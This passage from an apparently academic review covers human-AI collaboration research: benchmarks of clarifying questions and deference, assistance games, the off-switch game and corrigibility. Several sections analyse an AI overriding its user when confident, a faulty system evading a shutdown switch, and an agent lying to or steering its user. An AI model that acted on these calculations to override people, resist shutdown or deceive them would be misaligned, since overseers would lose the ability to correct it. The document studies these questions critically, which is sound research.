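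Wu and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. They compared one trained version with the original model and with the original instructed to ask questions. The original solved 9.3% of coding problems, the instructed version 11.0% and the trained version 13.0%. On hard mathematics problems, the rates were 11.0%, 12.5% and 16.5%. The paper highlights an 18.5% gain in task performance, which is relative to the best untrained version. The absolute gains are a few percentage points. Training with rewards based only on the immediate reply worked less well, even when those rewards had the same components.

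After training only on coding, the model also asked for clarification more often when answering questions about a text. It asked on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before the training, while GPT-4o, a much stronger model of the same period, asked on 15%. But it also asked needlessly on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%, so the training had made it more likely to ask but only somewhat better at recognizing when it needed to.

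In a user study, 201 online workers each wrote a document with the original model, the instructed version or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. People took longest with the instructed version, and one complained that it repeatedly asked the same questions. Another participant said the trained model still asked for information they had already given it. Participants rated quality themselves, and the study did not cover coding or mathematics.

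The case against rewarding single replies also applies to rewarding single conversations. Suppose an agent spends three minutes asking an archaeologist how she dates her sites, and this saves her one minute in every later session. If the reward counts only the next two sessions, asking loses a minute overall, so training would teach the agent not to ask. Over 20 sessions, asking saves 17 minutes. Some harms also appear too slowly to show up in a short exchange. If an agent does the whole analysis every time, the archaeologist may be pleased with each session but unable to defend the results a year later. CollabLLM looked no more than three turns ahead, and each conversation was a first meeting.

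A defender of Transfer would reply that a competent planner with the researcher's interests at heart can do this calculation itself, which is true if the planner chooses actions by predicting their long-run results. This is less clear for a model whose conversational habits come from rewards that covered only a few turns.

### How far simulated partners mislead

Most of these methods used simulated people at some stage, because training takes far more practice than real people can provide. Where researchers tested both, large differences between methods in simulation usually also appeared with real people. For example, fictitious co-play ranked first with a model that imitated people and with real people, and adding past versions of its training partners improved its results with both.

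Simulations were less reliable at ranking methods that performed similarly. Jha's cross-environment agents beat E3T in simulated tests between methods, but E3T scored higher with people. In one onion-only kitchen, hidden-utility self-play scored 107 with an imitation of people, while its nearest rival scored about 110, but hidden-utility self-play did significantly better with real people. Yu and colleagues found that the imitations produced only a narrow range of the games that real people play, so tests with them didn't show how well an agent could handle the rest. You's result for the hardest kitchen is another reason to be cautious about simulations, although with 20 participants it could be chance.

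A model that predicts human moves accurately is not necessarily a realistic stand-in for a person. Yang's two kinds of imitation model predicted human moves about equally well, but one cooked soup while the other stood around.

In CollabLLM, the simulated user had a definite target from the start, such as a summary of an existing article, but real users often don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft, as Wu et al. point out. GPT-4o-mini also played the user in both training and testing, so some of the gain in simulation may come from behavior that suits that model, though the study with real writers makes it unlikely that all of it does.

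### Whether a stronger learner would need this training

These experiments may show that cooperation needs its own training data. The strongest evidence is that adding weaker partners to training, with the same learning method and the same game, more than doubled deliveries with an imitation of a person. A much smaller model with the right training also asked about ambiguous questions more than three times as often as GPT-4o, which fits this interpretation. However, GPT-4o may have been able to spot the ambiguity but tended to answer anyway.

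The other interpretation is that these methods supply experience that a more general learner would gain on its own. Fictitious co-play and hidden-utility self-play used no human data. Jha's agents trained only with themselves, and became better with strangers because their tasks varied. The agents apparently needed training with the kind of variety they would later meet, but did not always need practice with other partners. A learner that generalised better should need less of that variety in training.

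Better-organised agents can learn more from the same partners. Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, split an Overcooked agent into one part that chooses the next subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another that carries it out. They gave split and ordinary agents the same kinds of practice partner and the same 48 hours of training. They report that the split agents scored over 18% higher with people, and more than ten times higher in altered kitchens. The designers wrote the list of subtasks by hand, so some of the improvement came from human knowledge of cooking that the agent did not have to discover.

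The first reading better describes the narrow agents in these studies. Each handled the kinds of change it had encountered in training but often failed with other kinds. These results don't settle the question for broadly capable systems, because none of the experiments varied general capability widely while holding partner training fixed.

An experiment could test whether greater capability removes the need for training with partners. Researchers would take a series of increasingly capable models, give half the copies of each model extra training with partners, and pair all of them with people they had never met. If the advantage of the trained copies shrank towards zero as capability rose, sufficiently capable models wouldn't need the extra training. If it stayed the same or grew, even very capable models would need it. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the best teams didn't all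 reach the top score. The models would also have to learn from the same text, because a stronger model that had read more accounts of people working together would already have had a form of partner training. Researchers would need to score the first session separately from later ones, since a model without partner training might cooperate poorly for the first ten minutes but catch up within an hour.

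## Whether stronger language models make better partners

A language model gets a kind of partner training before it works with a person. It learns by predicting text that people wrote, and much of that text records people working together, in code reviews, letters, forum threads and meeting minutes. Keeping track of what a speaker knows, wants and has misunderstood helps the model predict what that speaker will write next. The self-play agents that did badly with people in Overcooked and Hanabi had no such training.

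The case for Transfer is therefore stronger for language models than for game-playing agents. If the same training makes a model good at tasks and good at predicting people, models that do better alone should also do better with a partner. But people's writing leaves out much of what they do and think while they work. A model that can predict a person also may not use the prediction, especially if its developers later trained it mainly to finish tasks. The best tests of this argument measure the same models alone and with a partner.

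### How well models predict people

Suppose someone can have £40 for certain or a 50% chance of £100. The gamble is worth £50 on average, so a person who maximised expected value would take it, but many people would take the £40. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared language models' predictions and simulations of people's choices with a large dataset of human decisions. The models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, overestimated how rationally people choose. Their predictions and simulations were closer to expected value theory than to the choices people made.

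People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second dataset, Liu and colleagues found that the inferences models drew from people's decisions correlated highly with the inferences people drew. They conclude that the models match how people expect others to act rather than how people actually act. This may be because the models learned from writing, and people tend to write down the reasons that make a choice look sensible. The mistake can harm joint work, as it seems to have done for Carroll's planner in Overcooked.

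Those models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models. The nearest evidence comes from Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), who ran experiments on several families of language models, using designs that psychologists and economists had created to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. On questions about beliefs, they often gave the rational answer. These were the models' own answers, not their predictions about people, so they don't show whether newer models still expect too much of others. They do suggest that the answer could differ between people's preferences and their beliefs.

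*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer language models could predict the behaviour of people working together. Twenty-five pairs of people did the Map Task, a standard exercise in which a Guide has a map with a route on it and a Follower has a map with only the landmarks. The Guide describes the route in a text chat and the Follower draws it. Afterwards, both labelled each of their actions with what they had been thinking, such as whether they thought their partner had understood, and whether they were carrying out an agreed plan or repairing a mistake. The models then tried to predict the next action and the labels.

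GPT-5.5 correctly predicted which of five kinds of action the Follower would take next 56–59% of the time. It identified the Follower's view of the partner 70–75% of the time, but the Guide's only 36–37%. It identified what Followers were trying to do 59–60% of the time, and what Guides were trying to do 29–32%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well, and somewhat better on the Guide's view of the partner.

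Even the better figures are less impressive than they look. People chose the label "understood and aligned" for their partner about 65% of the time in the test sessions, so always guessing that label would have come close to GPT-5.5's result for Followers. This comparison is rough because the 65% covers both roles. The models also saw the labels the person had given to earlier actions, which an agent in actual use would not have.

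After Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the other sessions, it predicted what Followers were thinking better than both. It identified their view of the partner 84% of the time. It had no such advantage with Guides, and a larger model with the same training did worse than the small one on most measures. So for Followers, training on the right examples could matter more than a model's general ability. Guides' thoughts were harder to predict because they included planning and monitoring that Guides never put into the chat. An agent working with the archaeologist faces the same difficulty, since most of what she means by "the later sites" is not in her messages.

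### Knowing when the person is better placed

An agent may be able to divide work well without inferring what its partner is thinking. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Takes the Lead?*, using a maze in which a language model and a person each controlled one figure. The pair aimed to get either figure to the exit in as few turns as possible, and only one figure could move per turn. The model decided whether to move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction, which the person could ignore. The model received a description of the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

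The experimenters controlled who was better placed. If *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>H</sub> are the shortest distances to the exit for the agent's figure and the human's, the human advantage is

Δ = *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>.

They set Δ at −2, 0 or +2, with the nearer figure always five moves from the exit. The model had to work out these distances from the map. Four models played with four people on ten mazes under each of the three conditions, for a total of 480 games. Each game ended after ten turns if neither figure had reached the exit.

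Every model had first attempted 50 similar mazes alone. *Efficiency* in the table is the fewest possible turns divided by the turns taken, averaged over games. A game not finished in ten turns counts as 0.

| Model | Efficiency alone | First turn given to person: agent closer | First turn given to person: equal | First turn given to person: person closer | Team efficiency, person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
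| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 0.97 |
| Command A+ | 0.96 | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 0.71 |
| Command R | 0.20 | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 0.31 |

The three models that could solve the maze alone gave the person the first turn when that saved time and almost never otherwise. Command R, which finished only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person often but regardless of who was closer. Over all three conditions, it gave away more first turns than any of the strong models but was the worst partner, so counting how often an agent turns to its partner would have been a misleading measure of cooperation.

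These results support Transfer, but in the last column, Command A+ and Qwen differed greatly in joint skill despite being almost equally good alone, even in a task this simple. When the person was better placed, Qwen's teams were close to perfect, while Command A+'s averaged 0.71. An agent that ignored the person in this condition and walked its own seven steps would have scored the same (5/7), so Command A+'s teams gained nothing on average from working together, even though Command A+ usually gave the person the first turn. Over whole games, when one figure was closer to the exit, Command A+ chose the farther one on 23% of turns, and 18% of the directions it chose or suggested did not shorten the route.

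The study is small, with 25-cell mazes and four human players who were all authors of the paper, so Li and colleagues present the results as a description of these games, not as an estimate for people in general. The interval around each 82.5% runs from about 60% to 100%. Three models were near the top of the solo scale and one was near the bottom, so the results don't show how selectivity changes in between. Command R is a 2024 model that ran without step-by-step reasoning, so it differed from the others in more than its skill at mazes.

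The task also requires little of a partner model. The model can see the person's advantage as a distance on a map, and the person can do well by following the suggested direction. The instructions called the partner a "teammate" and didn't say that it was human. No model gave away a first turn without a suggestion, which is sensible when only the model sees the whole maze. In the archaeology case, the researcher's advantage is her knowledge of the sites, which the agent can't measure by counting squares.

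### When the user has to act

Guiding someone through a task is harder when they hold some of the controls and have to report what happened. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *τ²-Bench* with simulated calls to a phone company. The agent could change the customer's account, but only the customer, played by GPT-4.1, could look at the phone, restart it or turn off airplane mode. In a comparison condition, the agent also operated the phone, with no customer involved.

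The agent based on GPT-4.1 solved about 52% of the problems alone and 34% with the customer, a drop of 18 percentage points. The agent based on o4-mini, a reasoning model, solved about 67% alone and 42% with the customer, a drop of 25 points. The o4-mini agent was still better with a customer, but its lead shrank from about 15 points to 8.

Only part of the drop is a failure of cooperation. The agent without a customer received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it, so it had less to find out. The simulated customer also made mistakes that ruined the task in 3 of the 50 conversations that Barres and colleagues checked. Still, much of the difficulty seems to come from getting another party to do the right thing. Agents tended to do better with a customer described as comfortable with phones than with an anxious one who found instructions confusing. The models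 date from early 2025, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current systems.

### Who sets the terms

In *The Collaboration Gap*, nearly every model did worse at solving mazes with a copy of itself than alone. Davidson's team also paired different models, which is closer to pairing a person with an AI, since their abilities are unequal. They scored each pair by the share of the route it completed. The strong model o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

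The transcripts suggest why. When GPT-4.1 mini opened loosely, o3 partly copied its style and was less careful than in its own openings. It still proposed coordinates, but worked one step at a time without first establishing the whole map. In another test, Davidson and colleagues let o3 write only the opening message, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model. That message substantially raised the weak pair's score. The later o3 joined a conversation between two weak models, the less it helped.

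People usually write the first message to an AI system, often casually. If a strong model responds to a vague request in the same manner, it will collaborate less well than it could. But this is a guess about people based on conversations between models, and developers train models specifically to interpret users' requests. The instructions for both paired and solo work also told the models that they were being timed and should hurry. Haste probably does more harm to pairs, which still have to agree on what their coordinates mean.

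Small models trained to imitate larger ones had an especially large drop in performance when they worked in pairs instead of alone. GPT-5 nano, for instance, fell far behind GPT-5. Such training may preserve a model's ability to solve a maze better than its ability to discuss one. Grok-3 mini, which was reportedly built as a small model from the start, did better in pairs than the larger Grok-3. It challenged its partner's wrong moves and asked for agreement before continuing.

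### A user who changes the instructions

The most detailed comparison with recent models is *RealCLI*, from October 2026. It tested eleven models on 101 command-line tasks, running each model in three harnesses (the software through which a model issues commands and sees results), for a total of 33 configurations. Each configuration did every task both with complete instructions from the start and with a scripted user who revealed the requirements in stages, revised some of them, and gave or refused permission for risky steps.

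On average, involving the user made little difference to the results. In Claude Code, one of the harnesses, agents completed 47.4% of tasks alone and 46.8% with the user. But 17.9% of runs went from failure to success when the user was involved, and 18.5% went from success to failure. Models that did better with the user tended to ask for clarification and use the answers, while those that did worse tended to proceed with partial information.

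A separate collaboration score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the agent kept the user informed, accepted redirection, checked its own work, was honest about risks and left the user in control. The table shows a few of the configurations.

| Model and harness | Success alone (%) | Success with user (%) | Collaboration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Terminus-2 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 58.5 | 49.5 | 17.1 |
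| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 56.4 | 57.4 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Terminus-2 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Codex | 45.5 | 61.2 | 57.5 |

Across all 33 configurations, success when working alone correlates at about 0.8 with success alongside the user, but only at about 0.4 with the collaboration score. Both figures are calculated from the published results and are rough because the same eleven models appear three times each. A configuration that does the task well alone will therefore probably also finish it with a user, but it may not treat the user well along the way.

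The harness, or the software around the model, strongly affected collaboration. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed about as many tasks in Terminus-2 as in Claude Code, but its collaboration score was 14.6 in one and 53.5 in the other. This fits the view that cooperation is partly a property of the whole system rather than of the model alone.

The scoring exaggerates such differences. An agent passes a situation only if it meets every requirement, and it gets credit for that type of situation only if it passes at least 75% of the time. Suppose a situation has four requirements and an agent meets each of them 90% of the time, independently. It passes 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66%, of the time and gets no credit. An agent that meets each requirement 95% of the time passes 81% of the time and gets full credit. In two of the three harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0 for leaving the user in control because it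 didn't reach 75% in any situation of that kind. That is bad, but it doesn't mean that the agent never asked for permission.

The pass rates for particular situations are more informative. Agents passed 98.8% of the tests in which the user made a series of changes to the requirements, but only 54.4% of those that checked whether they still respected an earlier constraint, and 29.3% of those in which instructions from different points in the conversation conflicted. An agent like this would act on the archaeologist's latest remark, but might forget that an hour earlier she had told it to leave out the looted graves. Such agents fail to combine what a partner has said over time, and planning the current step better doesn't fix that.

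*RealCLI* tested agents with a script instead of a person, and the script was designed partly to set traps. Some of the failures may also be irrelevant to how well-meaning agents perform. An agent that doesn't ask for permission may have misjudged what the user wanted or cared too little, and *RealCLI* can't distinguish the two. Forgetting a constraint is more clearly a failure of skill.

### Asking when instructions are unclear

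A model that recognized gaps in its knowledge about its partner would ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning the user, and ran each model for 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively, after they had already acted on a guess.

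The newest results come from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Users left out some of their requirements, mostly in tasks that called for finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 asked 11.8% of the time, and no other model passed 5%. The first two are among the strongest models available, so stronger models may ask more often, although even these two usually didn't ask. The rates can't be compared with GPT-5.2's 52% because the tasks were different.

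The questions were also poorly aimed. Of the 609 that the models asked, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% something the user had already stated, and 23% no requirement at all. On the same task, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five did worse. The simulated users' answers were part of the problem. In one case, the agent asked which year was meant, and all four users answered 2025 or 2026, though the website had data only for 2024. A good partner would have looked at the site first and asked whether 2024 would do.

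The models were much better at following a stated preference about being consulted. On tasks that involved taking an action, they consulted the user in 78% of runs where the user had requested a review first, and in 16% where the user had told them to go ahead. An agent can evidently adjust to a partner's stated preferences, though it has more trouble noticing unstated ones.

*AM-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for limits on what an agent may do. When those limits were unclear, agents kept to them less well and seldom asked about them, and the estimated gain in compliance from asking was small. A simple count of questions is a poor measure of joint skill in any case, since an agent can raise it by asking about everything. *LHAW* (2026), the source of the incomplete tasks in *Ask Early*, also measures how much performance improves per question. (Training that rewards whole conversations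 can make a model ask more, though it also asks more needless questions.)

### How joint skill changes with solo skill

Joint success rises with solo skill, but the rate depends on the test. In *RealCLI*, ten extra points of success working alone came with about nine extra points with the user. In the phone-support test, a 15-point lead working alone shrank to 8 points with the customer. One difference is that the scripted user in *RealCLI* only supplies information and decisions, while the phone customer has to carry out part of the solution. An agent's own skill may add less when more of the work depends on its partner. Two models are too few to establish this, but it matches the games, in which superhuman skill helped more in capture the flag than in Hanabi.

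The collaboration score also tends to rise from one version of a model to the next. Claude Opus 5 scored 13 to 21 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 in each of the three harnesses, and its rate of completing tasks alone was 4 to 13 points higher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 11 points higher than its predecessor in two harnesses and slightly lower in the third, while completing more tasks alone in all three. These improvements are consistent with Transfer, but they could also come from separate training in cooperation. A developer that improves a model's planning usually changes its other training too, and may have trained the newer version to work better with users.

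Comparisons between models from different developers are less favourable to Transfer. In the maze, GPT-5.6 Sol played perfectly alone and nearly always recognised when the person was better placed. At the command line, it completed 45–59% of tasks alone, depending on the harness, while MiniMax M3 completed 28–31%. Yet MiniMax M3 had the higher collaboration score in all three harnesses, which suggests that general skill is not enough to produce good collaboration.

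## When an agent that means well should ask, defer or act alone

The premise of "Useful means" is that asking and deferring help an agent reach a shared goal, but how much they help depends on what the agent doesn't know. An agent that is 70% sure its partner will clean the data gains a lot by asking her, while one that is 99% sure gains only one percentage point, which may not be worth interrupting her for. If a more capable agent knows more, it has less reason to ask, and perhaps less reason to accept correction.

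### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the assistance game its usual form. A person and a robot (their word for any AI agent) play a game with these parts:

- a set *S* of states of the world
- a set of actions for the person, *A*<sub>H</sub>, and one for the robot, *A*<sub>R</sub>
- the probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>) that their two actions turn state *s* into state *s*′
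- a set Θ of possible goals, where only the person sees the true goal *θ*
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*), which both players receive
- the starting probabilities *P*<sub>0</sub> of states and goals, which both players know
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

The person and the robot both try to maximise the expected value of Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>H,*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>R,*t*</sub>; *θ*), the discounted sum of rewards over all time steps *t*. The robot learns to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If she wants coffee, it learns to make her some.

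The game doesn't require the robot to learn or the person to teach, but both can gain by it. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

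The robot has to know this plan to interpret her choice correctly, because what two staples mean depends on when she would have made something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's whole strategy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors worked out what the pair could achieve if they agreed on a strategy beforehand. They left open how two independent players, who both have a reason to communicate but start without a shared code, would arrive at such a strategy.

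### Building houses in Minecraft

Early experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used house-building in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't, so it has to infer what to build from the person's actions.

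A standard reinforcement-learning method barely helped. Most of its early attempts to place blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own building improved matters slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building, so that it could do the work itself. Their own method, AssistanceZero, keeps the shared reward. It trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next action, and the assistant learns to act by searching ahead with those predictions. They compared it with an assistant that imitated a human helper, pairing each with a simulated person:

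| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitation of a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen real people then built houses alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-based assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

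AssistanceZero also accepted correction without separate training. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This is what the theory predicts, since the broken block is evidence about the goal. But the assistant could only move, wait, and place or break blocks, so the study didn't test whether it would ask questions. The person also had the right answer on the screen, and deferring is harder to justify when the person may be wrong.

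### The off-switch calculation

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a single decision. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If the person always judges correctly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is, because she will stop the robot only when stopping is better. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, proposing is strictly better.

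People do make mistakes, and a simplified version of the game shows how much they matter. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the person judges it wrongly with probability *e*. Acting alone then yields

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

on average. If the agent defers, she approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, which yields

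10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

When *p* is at least one half, deferring is at least as good as acting alone only while *p* ≤ 1 − *e*. For a person who is wrong 10% of the time, the values are:

| Chance that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |

An agent will therefore override a person when it trusts its own judgement more than hers, and it is right to do so if its estimates are sound. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. But suppose an agent believes that its action has a 95% chance of being good when the true chance is 60%. It acts alone and gets 2 on average instead of the 5 it would get by deferring, a loss of 3. If the 95% were accurate, overriding her would gain it only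 0.5.

The agent can often do better than either option by explaining its evidence before it defers. If seeing that evidence reduced the person's error rate from 10% to 2%, an agent that was 95% confident would get 9.3 by deferring, compared with 9 by acting alone. Greater capability makes the agent surer of itself, which favors acting alone, but it may also make the agent better at helping someone else judge, which favors deferring.

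The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a bad action does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, an agent whose partner is wrong 10% of the time should defer unless it is more than 99.89% sure. At the original stakes, if asking her takes time worth 0.5 units, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. So an agent that wants what she wants should ask about the irreversible deletion but handle the column headings without asking.

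*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. It gives the person a probability of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>) of allowing an action worth *U*, where a larger *β* means more random choices. Under this formula, someone who misjudges a ±10 decision 10% of the time would almost never misjudge a ±100 one. This overrates people's judgement at high stakes, though the error favours deference. An agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and making it very unsure of everything would keep it safe but leave it of little use.

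### Wrong models of the person

The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimates of *p* and *e*, which both come from its partner model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does what it thinks she would prefer. The paper proves that, with an accurate model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. As the robot learns her preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

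The results changed when the robot's model left out something the person cared about. In simulations, the robot then obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. Suppose the archaeologist has no permission to publish a well-documented cemetery, so she tells her agent to leave it out. If the agent's model of her covers sample size and data quality but not permissions, it can't find a reason for the order, so it treats the order as a mistake and keeps the cemetery in. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient, because it had more ways to explain an order, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient one.

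Milli and colleagues also suggested how the robot could notice that its model is incomplete. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this recovered some of the loss. They advised aiming eventually for robots that judge which orders to follow, but erring on the side of obedience until the models are better.

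An agent can also misjudge how much a person is trying to tell it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot watching someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. A *literal* person just walks, using the grass and the pavement equally often if grass is allowed. A *pedagogic* person wants to teach, so she always walks on the grass if it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If she is actually literal, that belief will be wrong one time in three.

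Milli and Dragan proved that the second kind of mistake is never the better one to make. Write H<sub>0</sub> for the literal person and H<sub>1</sub> for the pedagogic one, R<sub>0</sub> and R<sub>1</sub> for the robots that respond best to each, and *U* for the shared payoff. Then

*U*(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>) ≥ *U*(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≥ *U*(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≥ *U*(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>).

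The first and third inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it is designed for. The second holds because teaching a literal robot helps, or at least does no harm. Taking a teacher literally (the second term) is therefore at least as good as treating ordinary behaviour as teaching (the fourth).

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on recorded behaviour from 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would see what they did. The literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. The researchers think this is because people vary in how much they teach. They also found that a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can lead a robot to worse conclusions about what they want. This is a difficulty for the Transfer premise, whose defenders treat understanding people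 as a matter of prediction.

An agent's mistake may be in how it calculates what is good for the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a system can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it computes the risky option as worth 2 or 54. It takes that option whatever the person says, because nothing she could tell it would make the safe one look better. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, while the most anyone can gain is 2.

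Adding an off switch that the system may ignore doesn't help. If the designers force the system to shut down on command, the average result rises to 0.9, but a faulty system will then avoid the switch if it can find a way around it. Better planning would make this problem worse, because the system would be more likely to find one. Carey argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors, and for a system with no incentive to remove the module.

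*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will respect requests to shut down if four conditions hold, including that the person never makes an unneeded request and that the agent knows everything she has observed. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are hard to meet. For example, an archaeologist who has spent twenty years studying a region has observed a great deal that her agent hasn't.

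### An agent that has learned all it can

Even an agent with good models will eventually stop being uncertain about what people want, and then uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to them. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this objection to the assistance-game research of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, and called it the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it has no reason to ask about anything else.

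In the off-switch calculation, each thing the agent learns tends to move *p* towards 0 or 1, and eventually *p* passes the threshold. Instead of deferring, the agent may also do better to study the person until it knows what she knows, and then act. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the only source of information about her goal. They acknowledged that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

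One reply is that an agent does no harm by ceasing to defer once it has correctly learned what someone wants. If it is right 99% of the time, that person is better off when it goes ahead. The objection then applies only to agents whose final beliefs are wrong, for example because they never considered the true possibility. But people most need an off switch when an agent's beliefs are wrong. MIRI's side wanted corrigibility as a safeguard against mistakes in the design, and the agent's uncertainty can't provide that safeguard because it is part of the same design.

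Another reply is that the objection sets a standard that is impossible to meet, because no agent that reasons well will keep treating someone as an authority indefinitely on a matter where it has strong evidence that she is mistaken. This seems right, but it supports the objection's main point, that a permanent willingness to accept correction must come from something other than uncertainty.

Assistance games also treat the person's goal as fixed from the start. An archaeologist often changes what she wants to find out as results come in. An agent that allowed for this would never finish learning her goals, so it would continue to have a reason to consult her, though that reason would weaken as the agent got better at predicting these changes.

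### Overriding, deceiving and steering

Suppose the agent is sure that the archaeologist is wrong to leave the cemetery out of the analysis. It could include the cemetery against her instructions. It could falsely tell her that the software can't exclude single sites. Or it could show her accurate charts, but only the ones that make the exclusion look arbitrary.

The lie is a failure of cooperation even if the result is better for her. Cooperating means adjusting to each other, and she can't adjust to something she doesn't know about. The lie is a milder form of Bratman's example of a car trip with one traveller in the trunk. The lie also removes the best chance of finding out that the agent is wrong. If the agent had said that it wanted to keep the cemetery, she would have told it about the missing permission.

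The lie may also be a failure of alignment, but an observer couldn't tell from the lie alone. If she wants to make such decisions herself and the agent knows it, the agent is misaligned, because it isn't trying to do what she wants. If it thinks she cares only about the result, it has misunderstood her but is still intent-aligned in Christiano's sense.

An agent can sometimes override someone openly without failing in either way. The archaeologist may have told it to correct obvious errors without asking, or there may be no time to consult her before a script overwrites the only copy of the data. The agent can then tell her what it did, and she can undo it or change her instructions.

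Steering is harder to classify, because an agent has to choose what to include and emphasize in any report. A reasonable test is whether the report would still influence the reader in the same way if the agent explained those choices. A summary that leads with the most important chart passes, but a set of charts fails if it persuades the reader only while she doesn't know what the agent left out.

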